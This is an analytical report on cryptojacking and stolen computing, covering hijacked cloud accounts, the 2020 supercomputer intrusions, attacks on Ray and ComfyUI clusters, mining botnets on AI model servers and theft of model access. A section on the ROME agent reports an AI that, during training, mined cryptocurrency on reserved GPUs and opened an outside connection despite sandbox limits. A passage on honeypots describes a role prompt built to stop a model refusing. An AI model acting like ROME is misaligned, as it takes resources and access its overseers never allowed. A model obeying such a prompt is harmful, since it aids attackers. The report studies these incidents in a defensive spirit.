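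The median also obscures differences between types of machine. Lang found that larger machines mine faster but cost proportionally more, so size makes little difference to the bill per coin. But extra memory or storage raises the price without producing more coins, so a cryptojacker who chose the cheapest suitable machines would run up a smaller bill per coin than one who took whatever servers were exposed. Cloud providers also sell spare capacity at a discount, which would reduce the bill further.

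The total may also be too high because some of the 40 coins may date from TeamTNT's early campaigns, when each coin took less computing power to mine. Monero issued about 1,500 XMR a day in late 2019 but about a third as many by April 2022. Even if the network's hash rate had stayed the same, a coin mined in late 2019 would have taken about a third of the computing power that Lang's team needed.

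The hardware and electricity used for the stolen work probably cost much closer to $8,100 than to $430,000. Honest miners pay for both themselves, and few would mine a coin worth $207 if it cost them several times as much. The rest of the $430,000 reflects the price of renting flexible, well-maintained servers, which mining doesn't need.

Electricity is the one cost that a miner on an existing server is certain to increase. When Trend Micro ran a Monero miner on one of its systems, average processor use rose from 13% to 100%. Its paper, *Probing the Activities of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency-Mining Groups*, estimates that this would raise the electricity cost of one cloud machine from $20 to $130 a month. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra $110 would pay for about 1,250 watts around the clock, which is a lot for a cloud machine that is often only part of a physical server. The estimate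 seems to assume that power use rises almost in proportion to processor use, but servers draw a good deal of power even when idle. In any case, the cloud provider normally pays for the electricity.

The ratio is therefore a reasonable guide to what a customer pays when a thief creates new machines to mine Monero on their processors, but not to what TeamTNT's victims paid.

### Mining on stolen and fraudulent accounts

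Thieves who control a whole account can choose their machines, and the provider charges for every one they start. The known cases vary widely in how much they cost for each dollar mined:

| Case | Source of the computing power | Coins mined | Cost of the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeamTNT | Hijacked servers | $8,100 | $430,000 (estimate) |
| Charles O. Parks III | Accounts opened by fraud | nearly $1 million | over $3.5 million |
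| Arrest in Ukraine | 1,500 hacked accounts | over $2 million | not stated |
| Attacks seen by Microsoft | Stolen accounts | not stated | over $300,000 |

Between January and August 2021, Charles O. Parks III, of Omaha, Nebraska, opened numerous accounts with two cloud providers under various names and companies and didn't pay for what he used, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York. He didn't break into anyone's computer. He told one provider that he was building an online training company to serve 10,000 students at once. He later boasted on YouTube that he had spent ten days writing a "crypto script" and hadn't worked for the rest of the year. Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison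 and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz.

Parks used about $3.50 of computing for each dollar he mined, a fifteenth of Sysdig's ratio. He mined Ether and Litecoin as well as Monero, and in 2021 Ether could be mined profitably on GPUs (graphics processors). Cryptocurrency prices were also high that year. Lang notes that most cloud servers have no GPU, which is why thieves who hijack existing servers usually mine Monero. Someone who can start new machines can choose ones with GPUs.

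In 2023, Microsoft reported that thieves who took over Azure accounts often targeted GPUs, and that the three models they abused most were Nvidia's T4, V100 and A100. On an offshoot of Ethereum that still used proof of work, these reached 25, 90 and 175 MH/s respectively. Microsoft suggests using a GPU's core count as a rough guide to its mining performance, but the A100 mines seven times as fast as the T4 with fewer than three times as many cores. Ethereum itself had abandoned proof of work in September 2022, so anyone repeating Parks's scheme after that would probably have earned much less per dollar of computing.

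The Ukrainian case involved more cryptocurrency. Europol (2024) reported that police arrested a 29-year-old man in Mykolaiv on January 9, 2024, on suspicion of mining more than $2 million in cryptocurrency on other people's cloud accounts. According to the Ukrainian cyber police, quoted in The Hacker News (2024), he had broken into 1,500 accounts at an American company since at least 2021 and created "more than one million virtual computers".

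A million machines can't have been mining at once for long, because the income comes to only $2 per virtual computer. Even at the 3.7 cents a day that Dahan's figures imply for a laptop, a million machines would have earned $2 million in less than two months, and the operation seems to have lasted for years. Most of the virtual computers must have been very small, short-lived or idle. The suspect may have replaced them constantly as the provider shut them down.

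The authorities haven't published what this computing cost. At Parks's ratio, the bill would have been about $7 million, or $4,700 per hacked account. At Sysdig's ratio, it would have been $106 million, or about $71,000 per account. The lower figure seems more plausible, since many of the 1,500 customers would have noticed a $71,000 bill early on.

### How bills, quotas and alerts expose mining

Cloud providers charge for each machine by the time it runs. They also set quotas on how much computing an account can use, often separately for each region and type of machine. A thief has to act quickly because every hour of mining adds to a bill that the customer will eventually see, but starting many machines at once is itself suspicious.

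Throttling the miner helps a thief avoid notice much less on a newly created cloud machine than on a hijacked PC. The new machine isn't running anyone else's programs that might slow down, and it usually costs the customer the same at 30% load as at full load. A thief who throttled the miner would only get fewer coins before the customer noticed.

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on November 2, 2025, in which attackers logged in with stolen credentials, checked the customer's quotas and had miners running within ten minutes. They created 14 groups of machines, each able to grow from 20 machines to 999. If the quotas had allowed it, the groups would have started with 280 machines in total and could have reached almost 14,000. When the groups had used up their quotas, the attackers started more machines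 individually. They also turned on protection against accidental deletion, so the victim had to turn it off before removing the machines.

AWS noticed the campaign when its engineers saw the same techniques in several customers' accounts. Its monitoring service had flagged logins from unusual places, unusual requests and connections to mining pools, and AWS alerted the customers. AWS says it did this quickly but doesn't say how long it took, how many customers were affected or what their costs were. The container package that the attackers used was downloaded more than 100,000 times, but one victim could account for many of those downloads. The attackers sometimes created more than 50 clusters (managed groups of containers) in one attack. If an attack used 50 clusters, each cluster ran ten copies of the miner and each copy downloaded the package once, that attack would produce 500 downloads,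 and 200 such attacks would produce 100,000.

Some attacks give earlier warning. Microsoft found that thieves sometimes raised an account's quotas up to a month before they started mining. In a case that dfir.ch investigated, attackers who had taken over an administrator's account asked Microsoft's support staff for the increases. Once the machines start, there is much less time to react. In one attack that Microsoft analysed, the thief set up all the machines in three hours, using accounts that had never created any. A low quota limits the loss even if nobody notices the attack, and Microsoft advises customers to lower quotas they don't need and to investigate unexpected increases.

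Parks got around both safeguards by being the customer himself. *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2024) alleges that he tricked the providers into raising his service levels and letting him pay later, and deflected their questions about his usage and unpaid balances. The scheme lasted up to eight months and used more than $14,000 of computing a day. When an account is stolen, the bill goes to someone who has a reason to complain, but the case can still take a long time to reach the police. The Ukrainian suspect had been active since at least 2021, and the provider took its information about the compromised accounts to Europol in January 2023.

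Nobody seems to have published an average for how long mining on stolen accounts goes undiscovered. According to Open Source Watch, a Google report from September 2022 warned that a single attack could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars within days. At Parks's rate of spending, a bill of $300,000 would take about three weeks to run up.

Google's figures on cloud break-ins aren't comparable across reports, so they are weak evidence that mining's share has fallen. In 2021 Google reported that 86% of compromised machines on its cloud were mining, according to Digital Money Box's *Google Alerts Users About Malicious Actors Using Cloud for Cryptocurrency Mining*. In 2022 it reported mining in 65% of compromised accounts. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) instead covers cases from the second half of 2025 that Google's security company Mandiant handled on several providers'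 clouds. Attackers targeted data in 73% of these cases, which probably understate mining because companies are more likely to call in investigators for stolen data than for a miner.

The same report shows a change in how attackers get in. On Google's cloud, flaws in customers' software accounted for 44.5% of break-ins in the second half of 2025, up from 2.9% in the first half, while the share due to weak or missing passwords fell from 47.1% to 27.2%. Some attackers installed Monero miners within about 48 hours of React2Shell's announcement, the flaw that Kinsing was using 14 weeks later. An attacker who enters through such a flaw usually controls only the server that runs the software, so the theft is smaller, but it may not appear on the customer's bill.

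Thieves are still looking for cloud capacity to mine with. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike saw a 171% increase in financially motivated attacks on the cloud in the year to June 2026. Besides mining, that figure includes attacks aimed at login details, digital money and access to AI models.

Stolen AI access can run up a bill much faster than mining, because the thief doesn't have to start any machines. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day in some of the cases that Google and Mandiant investigated. In the most expensive case that Tredger describes, someone sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and ran up nearly $1 million in charges for the victim. That is roughly $2 per request and $125,000 an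 hour, so a customer who checked spending every morning could have noticed only after all the charges had been made.

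## Mining on supercomputers and AI clusters

Most machines in botnets like Smominru had only a few processor cores. Supercomputers and AI clusters connect hundreds or thousands of powerful machines over a fast network, and an intruder who takes over the software that manages them may be able to use every machine. Cryptojackers have broken into both, but investigators have published much more about the break-ins than about the mining.

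### The break-ins of May 2020

In May 2020, research centres across Europe took their supercomputers offline within days of each other. RWTH Aachen's *Protecting the HPC account with MFA* (2023) says a little under a dozen were offline at the same time. The best known was ARCHER, Britain's main academic supercomputer, at the University of Edinburgh, which had 118,080 processor cores according to SecurityWeek's *Access to UK Supercomputer Suspended Following Cyberattack* (2020). TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* lists five German systems, with one cluster at the Leibniz centre in Bavaria, three systems at Jülich and one in Dresden. The Cyber Post, a news site, adds five clusters in Baden-Württemberg. Including ARCHER and two smaller British machines, the total is at least 13.

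The attackers moved between centres with stolen login details. Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) explains that researchers often have accounts at several centres, and quotes an anonymous administrator who blamed users for storing their login keys without a password. A break-in at one centre could therefore give the attackers a way into others. Davenport led the response at the University of Bath, which he describes in *An Attack on the Nation’s Supercomputers* (2026). He points out that a centre's staff can't check whether a user's key has a password, because the key is stored on another computer. On some systems the attackers also gained full administrator rights and ran a program that removed their traces from the logs.

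The reports of mining came from the security team of EGI, a European federation of research computing centres. The team described two sets of attacks, which it called Incident One and Incident Two. Infosecurity Magazine reported that, according to the team, both targeted academic data centres to mine on their processors. The Cyber Post reported that some of the hijacked machines mined while others only relayed traffic, and that in one case the miner ran only at night, probably to avoid detection.

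A miner on an office PC can run at night, when the PC would otherwise be idle, but supercomputers have few idle hours. Simpson, Whiting and colleagues (2020) report in *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* that ARCHER ran at 88% of its capacity in the first quarter of 2020. If the other centres were similarly busy, the advantage of mining at night was presumably that fewer staff were watching.

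### Did anyone mine on ARCHER?

There is no good evidence that the attackers mined cryptocurrency at the University of Edinburgh. A university spokesman called the reports of mining incorrect, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Cado Security's analysis is consistent with his statement, since the mining server that EGI found belonged to Incident One, while the attacks in Britain matched Incident Two. The two incidents were probably related, because the attackers logged in from the same hijacked machine in Krakow in both, but this doesn't mean they installed a miner on every system they entered. EGI (2020) said on May 20 that attackers had targeted multiple supercomputers and that mining malware had affected some of them.

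Davenport goes further and doubts that mining was the motive at all, writing that it "might well be camouflage". That seems unlikely for Incident One, because a disguise wouldn't need a miner that ran only at night. Those machines also sent their results to a pool server that Cado Security thought the attackers ran themselves, which is a lot of work for a disguise. The motive is much less clear for the British machines. Bath's team found signs of preparatory work but no evidence showing whether the attackers had taken anything.

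Because the pool was private, nobody knows how much the attackers mined. Cado Security found eight other servers that had used the same security certificate. One belonged to a supercomputer cluster at an American university, so the operation may have extended beyond Europe.

If each of ARCHER's cores had matched one core of the quad-core laptop processor in the RandomX benchmarks, the whole machine would have reached about 50 MH/s, the same as 29,500 such laptops. At the rate implied by Dahan's 2025 figures, that would earn a miner about $1,100 a day. ARCHER had cost £43 million, according to Davenport.

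### How the centres found out, and how long they were offline

ARCHER's staff learned of the attack from a warning. Davenport says it passed from the Jülich centre to the German branch of Cray, which made ARCHER, then to Cray's British branch and finally to Edinburgh. Simpson and colleagues confirm that Cray found traces of an attack that another site had described. Other centres had told staff at Bath to look for two files that no legitimate user would have. Davenport doesn't mention an unusual load on the processors.

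| System | Processor cores | Offline in May 2020 | Evidence of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCHER, Edinburgh | 118,080 | 11th to 21st | Yes |
| Balena, Bath | 3,000 | 13th to 22nd | Some |
| Isambard, south-west England | 12,000 | Part still offline on the 26th | None |

The Isambard entry comes from HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020), except the core count, which comes from Davenport. Isambard's operators took it offline as a precaution, but it kept working through its existing jobs for a while. ARCHER's operators also let running and queued jobs continue at first. If ARCHER had done no work for ten days, researchers would have lost about 28 million core-hours. The real loss was smaller, but nobody has published it. Simpson and colleagues put ARCHER's utilisation at 80% for May, which would be impossible if it had stood idle for a third of the month. Their figure must either exclude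 the outage or include jobs that ran during it.

Ten days of mining on the whole of ARCHER would have earned about $11,000 at Dahan's rate. The clean-up therefore probably cost the research centres far more than any mining could have earned the attackers. Before reopening ARCHER, its operators reset every user's password and login key, restored its local storage to its pre-attack state and added monitoring. Users then had to log in with both a key and a password. Routine account requests rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May, mostly because of the resets.

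Bath had a harder decision, because its team still didn't know which flaw had given the attackers administrator rights. They put Balena back into service without being sure they had fixed it. Simpson, Beech-Brandt and colleagues (2020) write in the July to September issue of *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* that ARCHER's operators had completed a root cause analysis, but they don't describe the causes. Davenport says that people without access to classified information still didn't know them in 2026.

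### ShadowRay and the exposed AI clusters

Ray is open-source software that divides an AI job, such as training a model, among many machines. Users submit jobs through an interface that often doesn't check who is sending them. If the interface is reachable from the internet, a stranger can run any program on the cluster, much as with an exposed Docker daemon. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, regards this as intended behaviour because Ray is meant for closed networks, so it advised users to isolate their clusters and didn't issue a patch. Public databases of security flaws list the behaviour anyway.

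In March 2024, the security company Oligo gave the name ShadowRay to attacks on such clusters. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe these attacks as the first known campaign against AI workloads. They write that the attackers had compromised thousands of servers, run miners on them, and stolen passwords and data. They also write that only a few thousand Ray servers were exposed at the time, so either the attackers had broken into a large share of them or one of the two figures is imprecise.

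In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign by different attackers, who may have been active since September 2024. By then, Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of exposed servers at over 200,000 in one passage and over 230,000 in another. They call this a tenfold increase, which would put the earlier number at about 20,000 instead of a few thousand.

The count of 200,000 exposed servers is a poor guide to how much computing power was at risk. Some of the servers were decoys, and Lumelsky and Elbaz don't say how many. Researchers may have set up more decoys after the 2024 report, which would account for some of the growth. The count also comes from a search engine that finds Ray's control pages. One page can stand for a single test machine or a cluster of a thousand, so the same count could correspond to much more or much less computing power. Nobody has published a count of the servers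 that the attackers controlled.

Once the attackers reached a cluster, they used Ray's scheduling to start their program on every machine in it. This is the main difference from the botnets of PCs and small servers, whose operators had to break into each machine separately. Some versions of the program first checked that a machine had at least four processors, and later versions required eight. Hijacked clusters also searched for other exposed ones, so the campaign could spread with little work by the operators. The comments and structure of the attackers' code led Lumelsky and Elbaz to think a language model wrote much of it.

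The attackers stored their software on GitLab, a site where programmers share code, and hijacked machines checked there for updates every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the account on November 5, after Oligo reported it. Five days later the attackers had a new account on GitHub, a similar site. When GitHub blocked that account on November 17, they replaced it within two hours. Smominru's operators had recovered about as quickly when a mining pool banned their wallet.

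### Rental value and mining income

Oligo's most striking example is a cluster of more than a thousand machines, which would have cost over $3 million a year to rent at on-demand prices. Elsewhere in the same report, Oligo refers to clusters with thousands of machines, worth $4 million a year. Both sums are what a legitimate customer would pay for the machines, and the attackers certainly earned far less from them.

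Dividing $3 million by a thousand machines and the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 34 cents per machine per hour, a typical price for a cloud server with around four physical processor cores. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of one Nvidia A100 GPU at $3 to $4 an hour, so $3 million would rent only about 85 to 115 A100s for a year. The cluster therefore can't have consisted mainly of expensive AI hardware.

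They don't total the coins that the attackers mined, although they published the main Monero wallet and saw regular payments to it. Two rough methods give an idea of what the large cluster could have earned:

- **From hash rates.** A thousand machines running at the 1,700 H/s of the laptop in the RandomX benchmarks would produce 1.7 MH/s. At the rate implied by Dahan's figures, that earns about $13,000 a year.
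- **From rental prices.** Lang's ratio of $53 in cloud costs for every dollar mined would turn $3 million into about $57,000 a year.

The second figure depends on Monero's price and mining difficulty in 2022, so the first is probably the better guide. Either way, the coins would be worth less than 2% of the rental value, even if the attackers kept the whole cluster for a year. Lumelsky and Elbaz don't say how long the attackers kept it, but one of the attackers' remote connections to a hijacked cluster stayed open for 22 hours. In one day, the large cluster would have cost a customer about $8,200 and earned a miner between $37 and $155.

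Lumelsky and Elbaz call GPU cryptojacking "a goldmine" because A100s are expensive to rent, but that price reflects their usefulness for AI. GPUs have little advantage in mining Monero, which may be why the attackers added a GPU miner and a wallet for another cryptocurrency, Zano, in the second phase of the campaign. They also reached first place in a new mining pool, but it had only a little over 100 registered miners. A modest hash rate can lead a pool that small, so the ranking doesn't show that they earned much.

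The attackers' access may have been worth more than the cryptocurrency they mined. From one machine, the attackers could reach a 240 GB archive of a company's source code, AI models and datasets. They stole database passwords and used some machines to attack websites. Lumelsky and Elbaz don't describe the attackers training or running their own AI models, even though the attackers controlled clusters built for that purpose.

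### The 60% limit and the machines at full load

Lumelsky and Elbaz say that the attackers limited their processor use to about 60% to avoid notice, but also report hijacked clusters running at 99% or 100%. Both could be true if the attackers used the full processor capacity of 60% of a cluster's machines, as the caption to one of the screenshots describes.

The attackers' program added up the processors in a cluster and requested 60% of them from Ray. Ray uses such a request to decide where to run a job, but doesn't by itself limit how much processing power the job then uses. The attackers could therefore take 60% of the machines and run each at full speed. Someone who checked only the cluster's average would see a moderate load, even though hundreds of machines had no capacity left.

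This probably doesn't explain every case. Several groups were attacking the same clusters, and some of the fully loaded machines may have belonged to a group that set no limit. The attackers also stopped rival miners and often the victims' own jobs. Like Kinsing's operators, they seem to have cared more about using the whole processor than about hiding from its owner.

The attackers also hid their GPU mining. On one machine, Ray's control page showed 0% GPU use while programs occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory. Lumelsky and Elbaz took this as a sign of a hidden miner. Idle software can also hold memory, so the readings alone don't prove that a miner was running, but an administrator who compared them would have had a reason to look further.

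### SANSAR and the false GPU readings

A year later, another group made such comparisons much less useful. Elastic Security Labs, a software company's research team, described the attackers' mining tools, called SANSAR, in November 2026. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) reports that Elastic observed the intrusion in late October. The attackers got in through an exposed Ray service, listed the GPUs, gained full control of the machine, and installed separate miners for its CPUs and GPUs.

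They also falsified the GPU readings on the machine itself. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool showed 0% use however hard the GPUs were working, along with random temperatures between 36 and 46°C and random power draws between 100 and 200 watts. Other software hid the miners from the list of running programs.

Anyone relying on these readings would have concluded that the GPUs were idle. Many monitoring systems collect their data from the same source on each machine, so a central display for a whole cluster could be wrong too. The false values aren't fully realistic, because an idle data-centre GPU normally draws less than 100 watts, with little variation. But defenders shouldn't depend on attackers making such mistakes.

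Once an attacker has full control of a machine, its owner can't rely on any reading the machine produces about itself, even one that looks normal. The owner needs at least one measurement that the attacker can't alter, such as the electricity the power supply delivers to the machine or the network traffic that leaves it.

A thief who can hide the load from the owner's monitoring by falsifying its readings has less reason to throttle the miner, and so could mine more coins on the same GPUs before anyone notices. The remaining limit is that the owner's own work slows down if a miner is using the same GPU.

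### ROME, an AI agent that mined during its training

The ROME case apparently involved no human thief. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, an AI model that carries out programming and other tasks by running commands on a computer. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, software scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Each attempt took place in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own limits on network access.

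Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from a team's training servers. Some were attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured limit on outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs.

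The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred during particular attempts in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs for those attempts recorded the agent starting the actions that led to the traffic. None of the tasks called for mining or outside connections.

*Let It Flow* describes two of the agent's actions as especially serious. The agent mined cryptocurrency on GPUs that the team had set aside for other work, which took computing power away from training and raised costs. It also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside internet address. This kind of connection can let someone at the other end send commands back past a firewall. The team doesn't say whose address it was or whether anyone used the connection, and doesn't link the connection to the mining.

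According to the paper, the team responded mainly with more training. They sorted the unsafe behaviour in their logs into three groups: harmful actions, breaking limits people have set, and being dishonest or hard to audit. They then built tests that hide a trap in an ordinary task. In one, an agent editing code finds that changing protected system files would be a convenient shortcut. The team produced examples of safe behaviour in such situations and used them in later training. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported in March 2026 that the researchers had also placed tighter restrictions on the model. The paper's account of the incident doesn't mention any new limits on the sandboxes or the network.

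It leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the mining, including which cryptocurrency the agent mined, how much it mined, how long the mining lasted, how many attempts were involved and where the coins would have gone. If the miner could earn anything, the agent must have got a wallet or pool account from somewhere. The agent may have copied an address from its training data, in which case a stranger would have received the coins. The miner may also have run without earning anything.

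Without the logs, it is hard to tell whether the agent decided to install a miner or ran a program that contained one. The second explanation is plausible because the team built its programming tasks partly from public code in more than 20,000 repositories, and public code sometimes contains malware. The team's own tests include malicious files hidden in a code collection. *Let It Flow* says that the agent was "proactively initiating" the relevant actions, which counts against the second explanation, but it doesn't include any of the commands.

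The paper also calls the mining and the outside connection "instrumental side effects" of training. "Instrumental" suggests they helped the agent with its tasks, but the paper says the tasks didn't require them, and mining wouldn't obviously raise the agent's score. Training may have made the agent more likely to try unusual actions in general, some of which happened to be harmful. That would also fit the irregular timing of the alerts.

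The agent used the GPUs and reached the internet even though the sandboxes were supposed to restrict it. The team doesn't explain whether the agent got around those restrictions or whether they had gaps from the start. Neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately replied to Axios's request for comment.

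## AI models run on hijacked servers

Many organisations and hobbyists run AI models on machines they own or rent instead of paying a company such as OpenAI for each request. They usually do this through a model server, a program that accepts requests, passes them to a model and returns the answers. Inference is the computation that produces those answers. If strangers can reach a model server over the internet, they may be able to mine cryptocurrency on the machine's processors or use its model for their own work.

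### How model servers end up open

Ollama downloads openly available models and runs them on the owner's machine. It has no built-in login check. By default it accepts requests only from programs on the same machine, but Zenity, a security company, reports that owners commonly change this setting and so open the server to everyone.

LiteLLM is a gateway that forwards requests to many models, including commercial ones that the owner pays for. By default it accepts connections from other machines, and checks who is asking only if the owner has set a master key.

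ComfyUI is a visual editor for generating images with AI, and people often install it on machines with powerful GPUs. Users can add components written by other people. Some of these components run any code they receive, so a stranger can take over the machine through an open ComfyUI server.

*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) cites a catalogue of roughly 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries. In *33K Exposed LiteLLM Deployments and the C2 Servers*, the security company Hunt.io counted about 33,000 LiteLLM servers on the internet. As with Ray, the number of exposed servers is a poor measure of computing power, and a LiteLLM gateway needs no GPU if the models run elsewhere.

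Mining and inference also require different kinds of access. A miner is a new program, so the thief has to get the server to run it, usually through a flaw or an unsafe feature. To use a model the server already runs, the thief only has to send a request, as an ordinary user would.

### PoeLLM

PoeLLM is a mining botnet made up mostly of AI servers. Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the telecoms company Lumen, described it in October 2026. Kapko (2026) reports in *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* that the botnet had compromised more than 3,400 servers since April and used them to mine cryptocurrency and find new victims.

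Most of the infected servers ran the AI tools LiteLLM or Ollama, according to *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026). Hundreds of others ran Gotenberg, which converts documents to PDF, or Gitea, which stores program code. The operator was therefore probably looking for any exposed software with a known flaw, much of which happened to be AI software.

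The botnet's name comes from a poem that the operator posted on GitHub. The malware converts four words from the poem into numbers that together form the internet address of the control server. The operator can move to a new control server just by changing the words, and did so at least a dozen times. Infected machines also carry out the attacks on new victims, so blocking one of them achieves little.

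*A Botnet Used Poetry To Mine Crypto From Over 3,000 Servers* (Kenney, 2026) gives the best figures on the botnet's size at any one time. The botnet peaked in June at nearly 2,200 infected servers, with up to 800 active each day. The total of 3,400 servers is more than four times the daily number, almost the same ratio Szappanos found for MyKings.

None of the three articles reports the botnet's earnings or describes its victims' hardware. At the rate implied by Dahan's 2025 figures, 800 servers mining Monero would earn about $30 a day if each matched the speed of the laptop in the RandomX benchmarks, and about $280 a day if each matched the 12-core desktop processor that SChernykh listed.

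The operator got in through the victims' AI software, but there is no evidence yet that the operator used that software for AI. The malware lets the operator run commands on a victim's server, and so potentially use the models on it. Ryan English, an engineer at Black Lotus Labs, told Kapko that the operator had created "a private army of AI-enabled proxies", but he also said that his team was still investigating what the operator had achieved beyond mining and scanning.

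A later piece of malware also hides its control server's address in a poem. Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026), an analysis written by the AI model Claude, describes versions of the malware from mid-November that offer Ollama servers a fake model. A server that downloads the model receives a mining component. The similar use of poetry is not enough to show that PoeLLM's operator made the later malware.

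### The ComfyUI campaign

In March 2026 the internet-scanning company Censys found a server on which an attacker had left his tools and logs open to anyone. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes a program that searched for ComfyUI servers in Amazon's, Google's and Oracle's clouds, starting a new round every three to four hours. The logs of one round give unusually detailed figures:

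| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Addresses on the target list | 105,210 |
| Addresses tried in this round | about 6,400 |
| ComfyUI servers found | 624 |
| Servers marked as vulnerable | 214 |
| Break-ins logged as successful | 97 |

If the rest of the list had been similar, it would have contained about 10,000 ComfyUI servers. Censys found only a little over 1,000 on the whole internet after it removed honeypots, decoy servers that researchers leave open to watch attackers. The attacker may have tried the most promising addresses first. His logs also contained many honeypots, so some of the 97 break-ins may have been into decoys. But he ran many rounds, so the total number of victims could be well above 97.

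The malware mined Monero on the processors and Conflux, another cryptocurrency, on the GPUs. Censys found that the attacker's account at the mining pool went from no income on March 11 to regular income by March 28, but didn't calculate a total. On processors alone, 97 machines as fast as the benchmark laptop would earn less than $4 a day, though the GPUs may have earned more.

The attacker's control panel had fields for each machine's GPUs, memory and hash rate, the figures needed to calculate each machine's yield. Censys published the list of fields but no entries. The only hint about specific hardware is that the attacker named a login key "a100", presumably after Nvidia's A100 GPU, and used it to enter a server in China. Censys couldn't tell whether that server belonged to the attacker or to another victim.

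Even with the entries, some of the coins would be hard to assign. When the malware found a rival miner called Hisana, it changed Hisana's settings to send the coins to the malware's own operator. From April, it also reserved Nvidia GPUs for itself, which would have stopped the owner from generating images on them.

The same panel managed hijacked machines used as proxies, which relay other people's internet traffic. Censys thought the attacker planned to sell access to them by subscription, but reported no customers. The attacker's first scanning tool listed the image models installed on each server, but Censys doesn't describe the attacker using any of those models.

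### Three ways to steal inference

A thief who wants AI output instead of coins can get it in three ways, and they differ in whose hardware does the work:

| Method | Hardware that runs the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model a victim already runs | The victim's | Requests recorded by researchers, mostly on honeypots |
| Use a stolen account at a model provider | The provider's | Large bills and an active resale market |
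| Install a model on a hijacked machine | The victim's | No case from Smominru to PoeLLM |

Only the first and last rows describe AI running on a hijacked machine. The bills for stolen accounts are the best evidence that criminals want inference, but that inference ran in a provider's data centre.

### Using the victim's own model

Between March and May 2026, Zenity ran honeypots that looked like open Ollama and LiteLLM servers. Three operators tried to use them as the model behind hacking tools, all on March 19 and 20:

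- **Strix** is an AI agent that tests websites for weaknesses. Its user sent it after a real French auction site and repeatedly told it to retry. Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt.
- **HexStrike AI** lets a model operate more than 150 attack tools. Its user checked which models the server had and sent the full set of tools, but named no target.
- **Codex** is OpenAI's programming agent. Its user replaced the normal instructions with a role designed to stop the model from refusing requests, apparently for taking apart the code of websites. In 18 requests, the user sent only test messages such as "hello".

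So one of the three operators tried to attack a real target, and none of them completed an attack.

Clark describes a longer case from June 2026, on an open Ollama server that the security company Sysdig could monitor. An attacker in India connected the server to a program that scans a target, looks for known flaws, writes code to exploit them and searches captured files for passwords. The model made the decisions at each stage. The program used the server for about eight and a half hours starting on the afternoon of June 12, while its developer kept adding stages, and for another six and a half hours on June 14.

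All the targets were on private networks, and some were practice applications the attacker had set up himself. Clark acknowledges that the tool might have a legitimate purpose, but using someone else's server to build it is still theft.

The tool probably used a modest amount of computing power. Its most frequent stage, the search for passwords, ran well over a hundred times. If that stage ran fewer than 200 times, the tool's dozen or so stages made at most about 2,400 requests in 15 hours, or fewer than three a minute. The tool requested at least seven models by name. Three were commercial models that Ollama can't run, which suggests that the attacker built the tool for paid services and then switched to a free server. Three of the other four were small, with four to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

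An attacker could have got that much inference without stealing it. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* notes that some providers offer free accounts, one of which allows 14,400 requests a day to an eight-billion-parameter model. But an agent can quickly exceed the limits on free accounts. The model server keeps no memory between requests, so the agent must resend all its instructions at every step. Zenity recorded a Strix prompt of 140,000 characters, or roughly 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Strix's instructions require at least 2,000 steps, so the server would have to read about 70 million tokens. Another provider's free limit is about one million tokens a day on most of its models.

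A server can often reuse its work on the unchanged part of a prompt, so the figure of 70 million tokens overstates the computation. Still, an attacker can send unlimited requests to an open server, and there is no account for a provider to suspend.

Honeypots are good evidence of what attackers try, because they record every request in full, but weak evidence of how much inference anyone steals. The number of attacks recorded depends partly on how many honeypots the researchers run and how attractive they make them. A honeypot also can't show how many other servers the same person is using. The owners of those servers would have the relevant logs, but they are unlikely to read them if they don't know the servers are open.

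### Stolen accounts and the resale market

Sysdig introduced the term LLMjacking in May 2024 for the theft of access to large language models. In the first case it reported, attackers broke into a computer, stole the login details for its owner's cloud account and tried to use Anthropic's Claude models through that account. Sysdig also found a proxy that could let customers use stolen accounts without seeing the login details.

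Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day, a figure Clark later described as a modelled worst case. By September 2024, attackers had begun switching on models that the account's owner had never used, and CyberInsider reported that the possible cost had risen above $100,000 a day. In 2026, Google and Mandiant described actual bills of that size.

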